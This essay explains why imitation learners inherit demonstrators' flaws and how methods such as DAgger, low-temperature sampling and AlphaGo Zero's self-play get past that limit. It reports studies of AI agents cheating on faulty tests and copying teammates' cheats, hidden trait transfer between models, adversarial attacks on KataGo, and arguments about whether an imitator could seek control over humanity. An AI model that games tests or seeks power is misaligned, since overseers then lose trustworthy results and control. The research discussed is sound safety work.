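# The imitation ceiling: how learners inherit a demonstrator's flaws, and the ways past it

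## What a learner takes over from its demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying examples from a demonstrator that can already do it. The demonstrator may be a driver, a chess player, another program, or the millions of people whose writing a language model learns from. The learner acquires a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the goal as replicating the demonstrator's behaviour, and generally not as improving on it.

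A program that copies well also copies mistakes, and nothing built into it pushes it to become better than the demonstrator. Brian Christian, who writes about computer science for general readers, describes this problem in the "Imitation" chapter of *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book on getting machine-learning systems to do what people want. The chapter covers children who copy adults, early self-steering cars, AlphaGo Zero (a Go program that learned from its own play), and a debate in ethics between possibilism, the view that one should choose what would be best if done well, and actualism, the view that one should choose what will turn out best given how one will in fact act.

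The main alternative to copying a demonstrator is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It needs a reward function, a rule that scores situations or outcomes by how good they are, and people often get this rule wrong. One bicycle-riding program collected more reward by circling as fast as it could than by reaching its destination. In *#92* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian explained that if writing the rule by hand is unsafe, the simplest approach is to tell the machine "Do what I do."

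Imitation works surprisingly well. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small neural network that took in pictures of the road and put out a steering direction. The first version learned from simulated roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) reported that the network could steer a van by itself after less than five minutes of training on a human driver's reactions. Christian describes a two-hour highway drive between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie on which Pomerleau never had to intervene. The network did not control the pedals or change lanes, but it learned to steer without Pomerleau having to define good steering.

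Human children also copy, sometimes to excess. Christian described experiments in which an adult opens two latches on a box and takes out food. When the box is transparent, showing that the first latch connects to nothing, chimpanzees skip that latch. Three-year-olds open both, even when they can point out which step is silly and the experimenter has told them to leave it out. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and five-year-olds do it even more. Christian's explanation is that the child thinks the adult knows the child can see the step is pointless, and so must have a reason for showing it. When the adult has a visible excuse for the extra step, such as an injury, children leave it out.

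So the child's copying rests on a judgement about the demonstrator. The standard way of training a program to imitate includes no such judgement.

### Copying by the numbers

That standard way is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Given recorded situations s₁, s₂, … and the demonstrator's actions a₁, a₂, …, training looks for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). This raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did.

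Suppose the records contain the same chess position 100 times. The demonstrator played a good move 90 times and made the same blunder 10 times. If the learner gives the good move probability p and the blunder 1 − p, its score is 90 log p + 10 log(1 − p). The score is highest when 90/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. The highest-scoring clone therefore blunders one time in ten, and a policy that blundered less often would score worse. The arithmetic would be the same if the demonstrator had blundered 90 times and played the good move 10 times, because the formula doesn't include the quality of a move.

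The same thing happens outside games. Christian pointed out that a company that screens job applicants with a tool trained on its hires from the 1990s will, by default, repeat its 1990s hiring patterns. Filtering out bad examples first requires a way to identify them. Tesla learns from its customers' driving and has to keep bad drivers out of the data, but a formal model of good driving would already have solved the problem Tesla is using the data to solve. Christian guessed that one could throw out the statistical outliers, but this would keep any bad habit that most drivers share.

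Three problems with imitation are easy to confuse. Inherited flaws are particular bad habits that the learner picks up from the demonstrator, like the blunder above. The imitation ceiling is the limit that the demonstrator's performance sets on a learner trained only to match it, so a learner that perfectly copies a decent club player will play only as well as that player. Compounding error results from imperfect copying. Small mistakes lead the learner into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more mistakes and ends up performing worse than the demonstrator.

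### Compounding error, and a cure that leaves the ceiling in place

Christian calls compounding error "cascading errors" and uses the car as his example. If the program steers slightly wrong on a curve, the car ends up at an odd angle to the road. The human driver was never in that position, so the records contain no example of how to recover from it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the size of the damage. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator's action, measured in the situations the demonstrator gets into. For behavioural cloning,

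J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a slip can happen at any of T steps, and each slip can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a learner slips about once per run. The bound then permits 100² × 0.01 = 100 units of extra cost, which is the most the whole task can cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. Actual results can be milder. If the first slip ruins its own step and every step after it, an average of about 37 of the 100 steps are ruined. That is still far more than one, and Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

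Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning. Then the learner drives, and the demonstrator supplies the action that he or she would have taken in each situation the learner got into. These new examples join the old ones, a new policy trains on the whole pile, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant,

where ε now measures disagreement in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Where the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1 the same numbers give 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit of extra cost plus the constant. On a task where one slip means going over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

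Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a bad driver falls off. More laps of human driving did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of training, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped from well before the obstacle, so the data had no examples of getting over one from right beside it.

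Both bounds, though, have J(demonstrator) on the right-hand side, so when ε is zero, each reduces to the demonstrator's own cost. A learner could still do better by luck, since the bounds are only upper limits on cost. But nothing in the training favors this, because every label DAgger adds is the demonstrator's own choice. If the demonstrator steers badly out of a skid, DAgger collects more examples of bad steering.

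### Samuel's checkers program

Christian's chapter describes Arthur Samuel's checkers program as a machine that came to beat its author while still depending on what he had given it. The original paper supports this, although the program was not strictly an imitator.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote the program, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features, and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Samuel supplied the list of features, which he called "redundant and incomplete", and the program had to learn whether each one helped or hurt, and by how much. It could also play both sides, which Samuel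 found especially useful early in learning. He withheld standard openings and other human advice on how to play.

The program therefore never copied Samuel's moves, so his level of play did not limit it, but his description of the game did. He had tried several abstract ways of scoring a position without the usual checkers concepts, and none worked. He also specified by hand that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have learned to play increasingly good "give-away" checkers.

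### Many demonstrators at once

The main exception to the ceiling occurs when a learner has several demonstrators, even without any new source of information. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one of the three.

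Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, applied this old idea to generative models, which learn to predict text or moves from human records. They first proved that when all the demonstrators face the same situations and contribute equally, an exact copy of the group never beats its best member, because it reproduces their average behaviour. A program that answered the question above in the same proportions as the three people would be right 60% of the time.

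The gain comes from lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each action with the probability it has learned for it. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable action, which is like taking a majority vote among the demonstrator's choices. In the earlier chess position, with 90 good moves and 10 blunders, the clone would then stop blundering. So one demonstrator can be enough if the mistakes are random deviations from a correct choice.

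Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion human games from the chess site Lichess to train separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models received the games as plain text, with no board and no rules, and then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

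Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety explains the result under the 1500 cap. In common positions, the moves played in those games varied less than in games under the lower caps. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The improvement was also concentrated in a few positions, which is expected if the models were mostly avoiding blunders. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

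Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, took the averaging much further in an artificial setting. They simulated 100 experts on a fictional world, each of whom knew only 20% of its facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only close to 20% at temperature 1.

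Real errors are seldom that independent, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share the same misconceptions. They describe two other ways a model can outperform an individual demonstrator. The first works when people write mostly about what they know, so that the training data on law comes mainly from lawyers. In the second, the model combines what different experts know. One expert knows the first link in a chain of facts, another knows the next, and the model joins them into an answer that neither could give.

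Voting makes a shared error worse. If three people are each right 40% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time. If most demonstrators make the same wrong move in some position, a model that imitates them will nearly always make it at low temperature.

### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

Some inherited traits are hard to find in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a "student" model takes on a trait of the "teacher" model whose output it trains on, although the output has no apparent connection with the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love, say, pandas, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered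 out malformed output and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction.

The original finding held up. In one extension, where the instruction concerned Donald Trump, a student built on the model Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect reversed for some animals, and one model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

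How much this matters for ordinary training is in dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by freezing the model and adjusting a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended heavily on context. One Qwen student chose the wolf in about 50% of answers when given the standard opening instruction from its training, and in about 13% without it.

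Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found transfer without LoRA, so the strong form of the objection fails. But their model was far smaller than Qwen, and the effect may still be fragile in larger models. They also found much weaker transfer between different models. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started as the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of training data.

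How often the teacher uses each number explains part of the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies, and 40–92% of the transfer remained in their smaller models. A learner that matches its demonstrator's output also matches such frequencies, whether or not they are relevant to the task.

Bad habits can also spread without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest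 work. Susceptibility varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

This is copying within a task. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents were responding to what was in their context. The carry-over to new problems is consistent with this. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

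Example was not the only cause of cheating. Of 68 lone agents whose instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated with no cheat to copy. Of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such instruction, 4 cheated. Some of the spread therefore probably comes from agents treating acceptance as permission. Rejection gave only partial protection. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated.

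## When the learner cannot follow through: possibilism and actualism

Copying an expert exactly can still go wrong, because an expert's move may be good only for someone who can play what comes next. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Alignment Problem*, Christian makes this point with a remark by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, about players who memorise moves without understanding them and get stuck when their memory runs out. In a related passage from *How Life Imitates Chess* (2007), quoted on the blog Athenarium, Kasparov and Greengard write that a young player can get ahead by imitating the top grandmasters but needs ideas of his own to challenge them.

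Suppose a master gives up a knight for an attack that wins if the next five moves are all correct and loses otherwise. A quiet move would have left the chances even. If the master finds each of the five moves 99% of the time, the attack wins with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. A learner who finds each one 80% of the time wins with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So the sacrifice raises the master's chances from 50% to 95% but lowers the learner's to 33%. Unlike compounding error, which starts with a slip, this problem starts with a move the learner copied perfectly.

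Moral philosophers have long argued about how to choose a first step when one might not do the rest properly. Christian connects Kasparov's remark to this debate.

### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that the student will soon give as a job talk. Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith, introduced the case in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

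1. Procrastinate agrees and reviews the paper. The student gets a first-rate job offer.
2. Procrastinate declines. The student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer.
3. Procrastinate agrees and never reviews the paper. The student gets no offer.

Procrastinate is able to write the review. But if she agrees, she will freely choose not to write it.

Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to agree. They think a person ought to do an act if she can do it and it is part of the best course of action she can take over the rest of her life. Agreeing is part of the course in which the student gets the first-rate offer. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because they judge each act by what would actually happen after it, including what the person herself would go on to do. If Procrastinate agreed, the student would get nothing.

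Both sides accept that Procrastinate can write the review. They disagree about whether she should plan around her future failure, as she would around bad weather, or shouldn't treat it as settled, because it is up to her.

In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Yishai Cohen and Timmerman assign values to the outcomes in a similar case. Alice is invited to her ex-partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth +20, staying away and working on a paper is worth +15, and going and drinking is worth −20. If Alice accepts, she will drink. A possibilist compares 20 with 15 and tells her to accept, while an actualist compares −20 with 15 and tells her to decline.

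The argument works even if there is no definite fact about what Alice would do, though philosophers usually write as if there were one. If she would stay sober with probability p, accepting has an expected value of 20p − 20(1 − p), or 40p − 20. This is more than 15 only if p is above 0.875. So if Alice chooses as an actualist, she should accept only if she is quite likely to stay sober.

### The case against each side

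The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilists say she should, the student ends up with no offer. Even if breaking the promise would kill the student, possibilists would still say that Procrastinate ought to agree, because she could keep the promise.

Christopher Woodard adds a non-moral case. Smith would benefit from a trip, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane even if she bought a ticket. It seems odd to say she ought to buy one anyway.

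Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review. Given that she won't write it, she has a conditional obligation to decline. Michael McKinsey developed a related idea with several levels of obligation. Suppose Ben has three buttons, which would kill one, two and three people respectively. He ought to press none of them. If he is going to press one anyway, he ought to press the button that kills one person, though doing so is still unacceptable.

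Possibilists can also explain why a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, because the best advice can be false about what someone ought to do. Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, an adult should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right.

These replies make possibilism consistent but narrow its dispute with actualism. Someone who knows she won't write the review gets her practical guidance from the conditional obligation, which possibilists and actualists agree on.

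Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets people use their bad character as an excuse. A conscientious professor would have to accept the review, but Procrastinate doesn't have to, because she is unreliable. This is true even if the only reason she wouldn't write it is that she intends not to. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today.

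The actualists Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter reply that what a person ought to do depends on which options are being compared. Among the complete courses of action open to Procrastinate, the best is to agree and write the review, so she ought to do that. Between agreeing and declining right now, declining would turn out better, so she ought to decline, but her bad character does not cancel her obligation to agree and write the review.

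She can't both decline and write the review, but Jackson and Pargetter point out that she can still avoid doing wrong. If she agreed and wrote it, agreeing would not lead to a broken promise, so she would have had no obligation to decline.

Jackson and Pargetter have to reject a principle that looks obvious: if someone ought to do A and B, then she ought to do A. They have to say that Procrastinate ought to agree and review, but deny that she ought to agree. The debate grew out of this principle, which Hector-Neri Castañeda used in 1968 to argue that utilitarianism contradicts itself.

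Their view also gives strange answers when someone describes the options badly. Imagine a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and who would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If the options are listed as gambling and not gambling, their view implies that he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can correctly reply that he ought to go to work when all three options are listed, but this gives him no rule for choosing which list to act on.

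Possibilism can excuse a bad character too. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight or read the philosopher Peter Singer, and could give his spare money to charity tomorrow in either case. In fact he will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilists permit him to play, because playing and then giving is among the best courses open to him, while actualists require him to read.

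Securitism falls between possibilism and actualism. It counts a course of action as an option only if the person can now ensure that she will carry it out. Suppose Procrastinate would break her promise only because she would already be planning to break it when she agreed. If she decided now to agree and write the review, she would write it, so securitists say that she ought to agree. If no decision she could make now would lead her to write the review, they say that she ought to decline. Critics object that this still excuses some people for their bad dispositions, since a person who can't now ensure her own good conduct owes less than one who can.

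### How far the analogy with copying goes

Both theories apply only to acts that the person can perform. If a weak chess player cannot play the five moves after the sacrifice, a possibilist can agree that the master's winning course is not open to that player. The best course that is open begins with the quiet move, so the possibilist and the actualist give the same advice. An example about lack of skill therefore doesn't by itself distinguish the two theories.

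A possibilist and an actualist would disagree about a player who knows all five moves but always gets impatient after the second and grabs a pawn. The possibilist would tell this player to make the sacrifice and then be patient, while the actualist would recommend the quiet move.

Many real cases fall between these two players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman and Krister Bykvist both allow that someone may fail to follow through for reasons other than bad character, such as ignorance, a lack of dexterity, or an inability to understand the later act. For a chess learner, the reason is often ignorance. The learner is physically able to make five correct moves in a row but doesn't know what they are.

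Whether such a learner "can" play the winning attack depends on what "can" means, and Goldman gave two accounts. On her earlier account, a person can do something later if a chain of steps leads to it and she will be able to take each step when its time comes. By that standard the learner can play the whole attack, so possibilists who accept this account seem committed to recommending the sacrifice. On Goldman's later account, a person can do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. The learner would not find a master's moves just by wanting to, so by that standard the learner cannot play the attack.

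The debate is mostly about objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including ones the person doesn't know. A possibilist could say that the learner objectively ought to sacrifice the knight and still think it would be foolish to try, given what the learner knows.

Behavioural cloning follows neither theory, because it ignores what the learner can do and what it will do afterwards. A clone would therefore sacrifice the knight even where possibilists and actualists agree that it should play the quiet move. Actualist training would judge the sacrifice by how games turn out when the learner itself plays the remaining moves. It would probably produce duller chess at first, and the preferred move could change as the learner improved.

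### A robot that can only stack slowly

A learner's lack of skill can also make the idea of a "best copy" misleading. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock over a pile almost exactly as the person does.

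Each trial can end in fast success, slow success or failure. The robot fails with probability f and otherwise succeeds slowly. The person never succeeds slowly, so the two results match only if both fail. If their trials are independent, this happens with probability 0.05 × f, where 0.05 is the person's failure rate. That probability is highest when f = 1, so a robot built to maximise its chance of matching the person would knock over the blocks every time.

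A common way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. Measured from robot to human, it is the sum, over everything the robot does, of

(robot's probability) × ln(robot's probability / human's probability).

For a robot that always fails, the sum has one term, 1 × ln(1/0.05), which is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly and the sum then includes a division by zero. Always failing therefore gives the lower divergence again.

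The result changes if we measure the divergence from human to robot, which swaps the two probabilities in the formula. The person stacks fast 95% of the time and the robot never does, so the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does instead.

| | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person | 5% | 0% |
| Divergence from robot to human | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |
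| Divergence from human to robot | infinite | infinite |

Behavioural cloning maximises the probability of the recorded actions, which amounts to minimising the divergence in the human-to-robot direction. Its score includes the logarithm of the probability that the robot gives to a fast stack. That probability is zero for every possible robot, so they all score minus infinity. Strictly, cloning cannot rank the robots and therefore does not favour the one that always fails. In practice, the result depends on how the training handles the impossible action.

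Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot hardest to tell from the person. This depends on how one scores the judge. Suppose an ideal judge watches one trial, equally likely to be by a person or a robot, and guesses which it was. The judge will be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. The robot that always fails is harder to tell from the person only if the score also reflects the judge's confidence.

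The person wants a slow, successful stack, which no demonstration contains. Possibilists and actualists would both choose it, since the robot can't stack fast and a slow stack is better than a collapsed pile. But choosing it requires knowing that the goal was a standing pile, and none of these similarity measures includes that goal.

Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximise something. It could work out the person's goal and pursue that, or seek a high score from a rater who judges how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this sensible but is reluctant, because part of the appeal of copying was that it avoided the dangers of maximisation. He is less worried about people who are bad at the task, since a robot could copy a person helped by another AI system.

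### "Never does anything you wouldn't do"

A machine that copies a person is appealing, Christiano writes, because it "never does anything you wouldn't do." If the person would not plot to take over the world, neither would the copy. He thinks this would rule out most catastrophes in an unusually simple way. But the guarantee holds only for an exact copy, and he expects that most realistic systems will be unable to copy a human exactly in any rich domain. He concludes that the result then depends on how the system approximates the behavior it can't copy exactly.

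Michael Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more confident. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it probably won't do this.

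The two positions rest on different assumptions about accuracy. Christiano assumes that errors will remain and that nobody can say in general what form they will take. Cohen and Hutter need only a copy good enough that an error on the scale of human extinction is very unlikely. A robot that always knocks over its blocks is a bad copy but not a dangerous one, so Christiano's example refutes a claim that says "never" but does little to weaken one that says "probably".

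However, a good score in training is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a program copies a human exactly 99% of the time and does something no human would do the other 1%. The divergence from human to program is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, which looks nearly perfect, but the divergence from program to human is infinite. Cloning minimises the first, so a program can score very well and still do things that no human would do.

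Scattered errors would be unlikely to cause a takeover. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being inhuman, the chance of ten such actions in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. A takeover would need a mechanism in or behind the program to coordinate the errors. Most of the six opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut involve such a mechanism.

They attribute one of these to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Predicting people very well may require deciding what to pay attention to, and the part of the program that makes those decisions would have accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity, so this part would try to gain that control.

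Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would have no reason to believe that it could affect the outside world. Its past choices have affected only the calculation of the next prediction, so a model of that calculation alone explains all their effects so far. A model in which those choices also change events on Earth needs extra detail about effects that have never occurred, so a learner that prefers simple explanations should reject it. They add that making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and the case for seizing power is most plausible for long-term goals.

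Another of the arguments is Christiano's own, which he considers possibly rather than probably correct. A predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. Those beings could imitate human behaviour faithfully for a long time and then insert a few well-timed mistakes that serve their own interests. If the predictor gave the hypothesis enough weight, it would reproduce the mistakes. Cohen and Hutter answer that such beings would have to pick our world out of a range of worlds worth influencing, and that a hypothesis that specifies our world within the same range, without the beings, is simpler and explains the data equally well.

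This reply is persuasive, but it assumes that the predictor favours simpler explanations in the way Cohen and Hutter describe. It concerns what a well-behaved learner would believe, and a trained network might not be well-behaved.

Their conclusion also applies only to programs that purely imitate. Developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed that this penalty can't be relied on to control an advanced agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs many hypotheses about what a trusted person would do. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

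## Training on an improved version of oneself: AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification

A learner can keep copying and still get better if its demonstrator gets better too. One way to arrange this is to use the learner itself, with extra help, as the demonstrator. In the amplification step, the model gets help such as time to look ahead or several copies of itself to consult, so it can produce better answers than it gives alone. Distillation then trains the model to give those better answers straight away, without the help. With the same help, the improved model makes a better demonstrator, and the cycle repeats.

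The best-known example comes from the board game Go. To build AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind first trained a move-suggesting network to predict the moves of human experts. It then improved the network through self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* reports that an early version beat the European champion 5–0.

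AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains that expert records can be expensive or unavailable, and that even reliable ones may impose a "ceiling" on a system that learns from them.

### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network that starts with random weights. For each board position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the game's result, where +1 is a win for the player to move and −1 is a loss.

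Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position. At every step, the simulation adds a bonus to each move's average forecast from earlier simulations and takes the move with the highest total. The bonus is larger for moves the network rates more highly, and it shrinks as simulations try the move more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result from there, and the program updates the average for each move along the line. As the search continues, simulations increasingly try moves that lead to good positions instead of moves that only looked good at first.

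Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a search of 800 simulations visits them 100, 650 and 50 times. Dividing by 800 gives new training targets of 0.125, 0.8125 and 0.0625. The network gave the first move the highest probability, but the search found that the second leads to better positions.

The program picks a move according to these shares, and the game goes on until the rules decide a winner. Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search's shares π, and the result z, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the loss

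l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. In the example, it starts at about 1.17 and falls to its minimum, 0.60, when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term penalises extreme settings, which helps prevent the network from memorising its examples.

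The middle term is the behavioural cloning score with its sign reversed, so AlphaGo Zero is also an imitator. It copies a player that has looked ahead using forecasts trained to match the results of real games.

Two further steps help the network keep improving. The program mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. A new network takes over generating games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network.

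### Three days without human games

The first full run took about three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

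Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human expert moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training, even though the network trained on human moves remained better at predicting what professionals would play.

Distillation never made the network as strong alone as it was when amplified by search. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. With search, its rating was 5,185. On this scale, a player rated just 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of games.

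The extra information came from the rules. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect copy of them, which it used to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. (It was also given the facts that the board is a grid and that it looks the same after a rotation or reflection.) Human players know the rules too, but they had not seen the results of the millions of new games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Self-play requires rules that can determine the result of a game, however strange the position. Unlike Samuel's checkers program, AlphaGo Zero didn't need a hand-written list of features.

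### Weak spots that self-play leaves behind

A Go program can have flaws even if it doesn't learn from human games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an opponent on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts have learned to do the same.

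In theory, idealised self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play covers only the positions that the player and its copy choose to enter. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that a network rated as good for White when it was good for Black, and that the ordinary search never visited. Such positions don't appear in the training games, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The paper proposes a search that seeks out positions the network misevaluates.

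Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but another attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.
- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender gave partial protection. A fresh attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the final round still won 42% at 65,536.
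- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design first used for images, left a program that lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The transformer result makes self-play a more likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out a weakness in neural networks generally. A program that only plays against its equal may never learn to judge the rings correctly, because neither side tries to exploit them. Defending against a known attack took little compute, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the imperfections of programs of this kind.

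So self-play can remove the ceiling on a program's average play without bringing its worst play up to the level of an amateur.

### Language models and answers that a program can check

Language models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model tries many solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A solution doesn't have to resemble anything a person wrote. The checks must be reliable, because a faulty test, like the one in Vaid's experiments, can reward cheating.

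Mathematics suits this approach because people or programs can check a finished proof. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The technology site The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model can't have copied the disproof, because nobody had one. It might still have combined ideas that different mathematicians already had, so the result doesn't show how much training on checkable answers contributed.

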